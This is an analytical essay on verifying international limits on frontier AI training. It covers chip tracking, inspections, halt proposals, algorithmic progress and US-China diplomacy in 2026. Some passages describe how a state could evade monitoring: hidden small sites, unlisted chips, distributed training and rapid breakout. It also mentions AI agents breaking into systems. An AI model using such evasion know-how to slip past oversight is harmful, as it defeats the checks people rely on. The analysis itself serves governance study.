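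New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that American officials want China to join a replacement because the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. China has always refused. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that it refuses because its arsenal is much smaller than America's or Russia's.

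China would have a similar reason to refuse a freeze on AI while its models were seven months behind. The United States wants a limit on warheads, where China is catching up quickly, but has shown little interest in a limit on AI, where it believes it is well ahead. A treaty that offered the weaker side something in return, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, would have a better chance than a simple freeze.

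### Civilian and military uses

Why did inspections work for missiles but not for germs? The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Katzke and Futerman rely on, give two conditions that make a technology easier to control:

- **Distinguishability:** inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones. An intermediate-range missile has no civilian use, but a fermentation tank can produce either vaccines or anthrax.
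- **Low integration:** the technology is not woven into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors can then examine it without seeing much else.

Agreement is hardest when a technology is both highly integrated and hard to distinguish by military or civilian use. Inspectors have to look more closely to tell the uses apart, and because the technology is so widely used, a closer look also reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty.

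Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general fails both tests. The same model can summarise medical records or intelligence reports, and armies, banks and schools all use such models. But they claim that a project to build superintelligence would pass. It would need the largest data centres, which would distinguish it from most civilian work, and superintelligence can't already be part of any economy because it doesn't exist yet. States could also keep the chips that train such a system apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors of the training chips would learn little about the military ones.

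Their claim about distinguishability is only partly right. Inspectors could tell a giant training run from a hospital's software, but they would find it much harder to tell a run meant to produce superintelligence from one meant to produce next year's commercial model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would use much the same methods for both, and can't be sure beforehand which one a run will produce. A treaty could avoid this problem by banning every run above a certain size, much as the INF Treaty banned missiles regardless of their warheads, but the ban would also prevent the civilian benefits of larger models.

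The claim about integration is weaker. The companies, chips and data centres that could produce a superintelligence are already part of the economy, even if a superintelligence itself may not be. A company might use a data centre to answer customers' questions one month and to train a new model the next. Under its AI Plus initiative, China aims to spread AI through almost the whole economy by 2030, and the United States is pursuing something similar. Both conditions will probably become harder to meet the longer states wait to reach an agreement.

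Katzke and Futerman also note that their argument depends on training staying concentrated. If developers learned to spread a training run across many small sites, or to build superintelligence with far fewer chips, a secret project would be harder to tell apart from ordinary business.

### What inspectors could check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford Martin School report by Ben Harack and others, concludes that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative new technology, though they would need to prepare first. No single method would be enough, but a system of checks could follow the computing power from the factory to the finished model.

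1. **Chip production and sales.** Only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, and most of those are in Taiwan. Inspectors could count chips as they leave, record their serial numbers and require owners to report every sale.
2. **Data centres.** Satellites can photograph large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Electricity records show how much power a site uses, but not whether its chips are training a model or running one.
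3. **Training runs.** Developers would declare large runs in advance. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they are working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training, and they would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched.
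4. **Inspections.** Inspectors would visit sites to count chips and check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, because a large training run has to move a lot of data quickly.
5. **Whistleblowers.** Employees could report a secret project in return for protection and perhaps a new home abroad. In 1986 a technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's secret nuclear weapons programme.

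The size of the training run determines which of these methods can find it. An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day. The table is based on 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Operations in the training run | H100 chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power |
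|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |

A computing site that draws 40 megawatts, enough for a small town, would be hard to hide for long. But a site that draws 0.4 megawatts uses only about as much power as 300 American homes, so a satellite would probably miss it in an ordinary office building. To enforce a low limit, inspectors would have to know where almost every chip was. Newer chips make this harder because a training run of the same size needs fewer of them.

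Random checks work well on chips that inspectors know about. If a site has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a banned run, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. But they can't find chips that aren't on their list. Iraq's secret nuclear programme escaped the IAEA because it wasn't on the inspectors' list either.

Existing chips are therefore a problem, because companies have bought millions of them and smugglers have moved some into China. China is also building its own chip industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could buy under licence, and that China was probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). As China makes more of its own chips, a treaty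 would depend less on records from Taiwan and more on inspectors at Chinese factories, like the Americans who lived beside the Soviet missile plant.

Several imperfect methods might still work together. Suppose chip records had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project, electricity data 40% and whistleblowers 30%. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one exposing it would be 79%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features built into chips to whistleblower programmes. But a government that hid a site well enough might defeat several of them at once, just as one crash defeated several switches at Goldsboro.

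Katzke and Futerman argue that the checks don't need to be perfect. Inspectors only have to make compliance likely enough in a trust dilemma, whereas they would need to catch almost every cheat in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Transparency and security

Inspections can make the inspected state less safe. An inspector who sees where a data centre gets its power and cooling also learns how to sabotage it. One who examines a training run might learn the methods behind it or steal the finished model. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is that a state has to reveal enough to prove it is complying without revealing so much that it endangers itself.

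Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma can illustrate the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. In their example, a country gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one in nine. If a country that holds back also admits inspectors, and the secrets they learn reduce its payoff by 3, that chance must be above four in nine.

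1. If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* − 3.
2. Racing is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1.
3. Holding back is better if 10*p* − 3 is greater than *p* + 1, which means that *p* must be above four in nine.

Inspections raise the confidence a country needs in its rival from 11% to 44%, so they must increase its actual confidence by more than 33 percentage points. If the loss from exposed secrets were 8, no amount of confidence would be enough.

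Verification researchers try to reduce this drawback by letting inspectors check one fact without seeing anything else. A sealed device that both countries had helped to design might confirm that a run stayed below the limit without revealing the model. Nuclear inspectors have used a similar idea, with equipment that measures a warhead and displays only yes or no. But each country would have to trust that the device reports accurately and doesn't secretly collect other information.

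Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could monitor arms control agreements and might even let countries make binding commitments. An AI inspector could in principle read a laboratory's secret code, report whether the laboratory broke the rules, and then be erased so that, unlike a human inspector, it couldn't reveal the code later. But states would have to be sure that the AI inspector was honest, which partly requires solving the alignment problem that the treaty is meant to give people time to solve.

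Katzke and Futerman think states would benefit so much from an agreement on superintelligence that they would accept losing some secrets. They see a lack of political will as a greater obstacle than technology. This is plausible if leaders share their view of the danger. A government that expected only a modest advantage or danger from advanced AI would have little reason to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

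### Proposals for a halt

The draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 is among the most detailed proposals. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could continue to use existing models.

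Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. This limit, which seems extremely low, follows from the limit on training. At the rate in the table above, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. MIRI admits that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

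Other proposals differ in what they would stop and for how long:

| Proposal | What it would ban | Who would enforce it | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium (2023) | Advanced AI development outside a single international laboratory | The member states | No fixed date |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Superintelligence, and AI with certain dangerous abilities | National regulators, later with an international body | After about 20 years |
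| MIRI's draft (2025) | Large training runs and dangerous research | A coalition led by the United States and China | When development could continue safely |
| William MacAskill's global convention (2026) | Frontier development, for a short time, once an intelligence explosion begins | The United States at first, then whoever the convention chooses | When states have agreed on new rules |

The consortium would settle who gets superintelligence, because its members would build it together. It would also remove the rivalry that makes them hurry. But they would still have to control the system and agree on who gives it orders.

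*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes a ban for a fixed period, which might make it easier to accept. But a fixed end date could cause trouble, since each country would want to be ready to race on the day the ban ended. MIRI's ban would avoid this by lasting until development is safe, but someone would have to decide when that is. If the United States thought that point had come and China disagreed, the agreement might collapse.

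The philosopher MacAskill would have states agree to the least in advance. They would settle most of the rules once they could see what they were dealing with, and by then leaders might take the danger more seriously. However, states would also be negotiating when the leading country was closest to winning, which is when RAND's model of a race with many rounds suggests restraint is hardest to sustain.

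Every proposal that leaves large data centres in place also has to deal with what arms controllers call breakout, when a country leaves an agreement and hurries to build what the agreement banned. A site with 100,000 H100s that were normally used to answer customers' questions could instead perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was designed so that Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb, giving other countries time to respond. A similar margin for AI might require smaller data centres, or chips that stop working without regular permission from inspectors.

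### Algorithmic progress

A treaty that limits the computing power used to train AI becomes weaker as developers find better training methods. If a new method halves the computing power needed for a given result, a training run just below the limit can achieve what used to take twice as much. This is the main technical objection to such treaties, and how serious it is depends on how fast methods improve.

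In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei suggested in early 2025 that it was falling by a factor of about four a year. Later that year Aaron Scher, who worked on MIRI's draft, argued that the factor might be as high as 60 a year for abilities that the best models already had. The next table shows how soon a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would match one that needs 10<sup>26</sup> today.

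| Estimate | Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Time until the limit is 100 times weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 7.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8-fold | 4.4 years |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 3.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 2.8 years |
| Scher | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

A treaty could give states most of a decade if the slower estimates are right, or longer if its members lowered the limit from time to time. If the fastest estimates are right, inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips almost from the beginning.

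These rates come from years when companies spent heavily on research and tested new methods in ever larger experiments. A treaty that banned such experiments would probably slow progress. Some methods may help only in very large training runs, and part of the fall Scher measured could come from training small models on the answers of larger ones. But AI systems that can do research might speed progress up again, even on a fixed number of chips.

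This is why MIRI wants to ban some research as well as large training runs. A ban on publishing certain ideas would seriously restrict science. The research ban would also be the hardest part of the agreement to check, because a researcher can work out a better method on a whiteboard, without the chips that inspectors can count. Governments would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and most researchers obeying the law. The treaty would therefore be better at delaying superintelligence than at preventing it indefinitely.

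### American and Chinese diplomacy

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only one use of AI and includes no way to check compliance. It would also allow an AI system to advise a president to launch, as long as a human made the decision.

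Before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, American officials proposed a way for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent explained that he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (War on the Rocks, 2026).

Both governments then published agreements on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the wording. The Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promises both but calls the first the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The dialogue therefore covers AI in general,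 though its U.S. name suggests a negotiation about superintelligence.

The texts set no date for the channel to start. The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that they also didn't define which incidents would count or what information the two countries would share.

Trump's remarks about the September talks were hard to reconcile. Beforehand he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. In the same remarks, reported by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, he described the talks on superintelligence as lengthy but also said that the two leaders hadn't spent much time on it.

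Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Officials' remarks after this meeting went much further than anything in writing.

| Meeting | In writing | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Trump: China also wants to leave the technology where it is |
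| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Chinese account: Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions. Trump: "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" |

In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for human control of AI. The account doesn't say that Trump agreed, and it doesn't mention the incident channel or any rule about military AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* nevertheless describes the Chinese account as a joint promise to cooperate more on AI, and reports that the meeting produced no major breakthrough.

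Bessent described the military agreement on American television the next day. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports his wording in full, and it contains two different rules. Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A missile defence system in automatic mode would break the first rule but probably not the second. VOA found neither rule in any written statement. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones.

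Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and the United States "must stay ahead". Trump told reporters that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but said he would oppose any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised the contrast between the two leaders. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and China had threatened to retaliate.

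On the same day, Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a declaration on peace. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the three leaders promised closer cooperation on AI, but the four-point text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) doesn't mention AI. It says nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but sets no date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

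A spoken promise may still affect what a country's armed forces buy if its leaders repeat it to their own officials. But other governments can't hold a country to a promise whose wording is unpublished, and either side can later claim it meant something different. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. That meeting would give them a chance to put the military agreement in writing.

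### Confidence-building measures

War on the Rocks describes the dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and reduce the risk of accidental war. Arms control, by contrast, restricts what a country may build or own. The September agreement restricts neither country's AI, includes no inspections and sets no penalty for breaking it.

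The Cold War shows that such measures can be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the 1967 war, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were only going to help the ship.

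In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between their warships and aircraft. Dangerous encounters became less common but didn't stop, and in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea. Under a 1987 agreement, the two countries also opened nuclear risk reduction centres, which the United States and Russia extended to cyber crises in 2013. In 2016 President Obama used the link between the centres to warn Putin about interference in the American election. The warning got through, but some of the interference had already happened.

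An AI incident channel could serve a similar purpose. Suppose the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company instead. The United States could have quickly told Chinese officials that it was an accident and not an American attack. But it could have done so only if it knew what had happened, and OpenAI itself didn't know for a week.

Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to report to each other. He thinks an AI agent that broke into computers in either country would probably trigger a report. Kyle Chan of Brookings would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes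 accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and thinks a threat to nuclear command systems should be reported directly to the two leaders.

Each side might also doubt what the other told it. A government that had attacked on purpose could claim it was an accident, and one that reported honestly would reveal a weakness in its systems. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that reporting a failure makes everyone safer but puts whoever reports it at a disadvantage. They think the two countries should still cooperate on incidents, because doing so requires neither trust nor a slowdown, and an AI attack could spread through software both use.

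The features that make this cooperation possible also limit what it can achieve. It might stop an accident from causing a war, but it would not stop either country from building a superintelligence or give developers more time to make one safe. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September agreement might already be close to the most the two countries could agree to, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

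Confidence-building measures have sometimes led to stricter agreements. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 asked European countries and the superpowers to announce large military exercises in advance. At Stockholm in 1986, the Soviet Union accepted inspections of such exercises on its own territory, although it had long called such inspections a cover for spying. The following year it signed the INF Treaty, which had far more intrusive inspections. A new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had much to do with both decisions. The INF Treaty also came 12 years after the Helsinki Final Act. Even at the slowest rate estimated in the table above, a limit on training would become 100 times weaker in less time than that.
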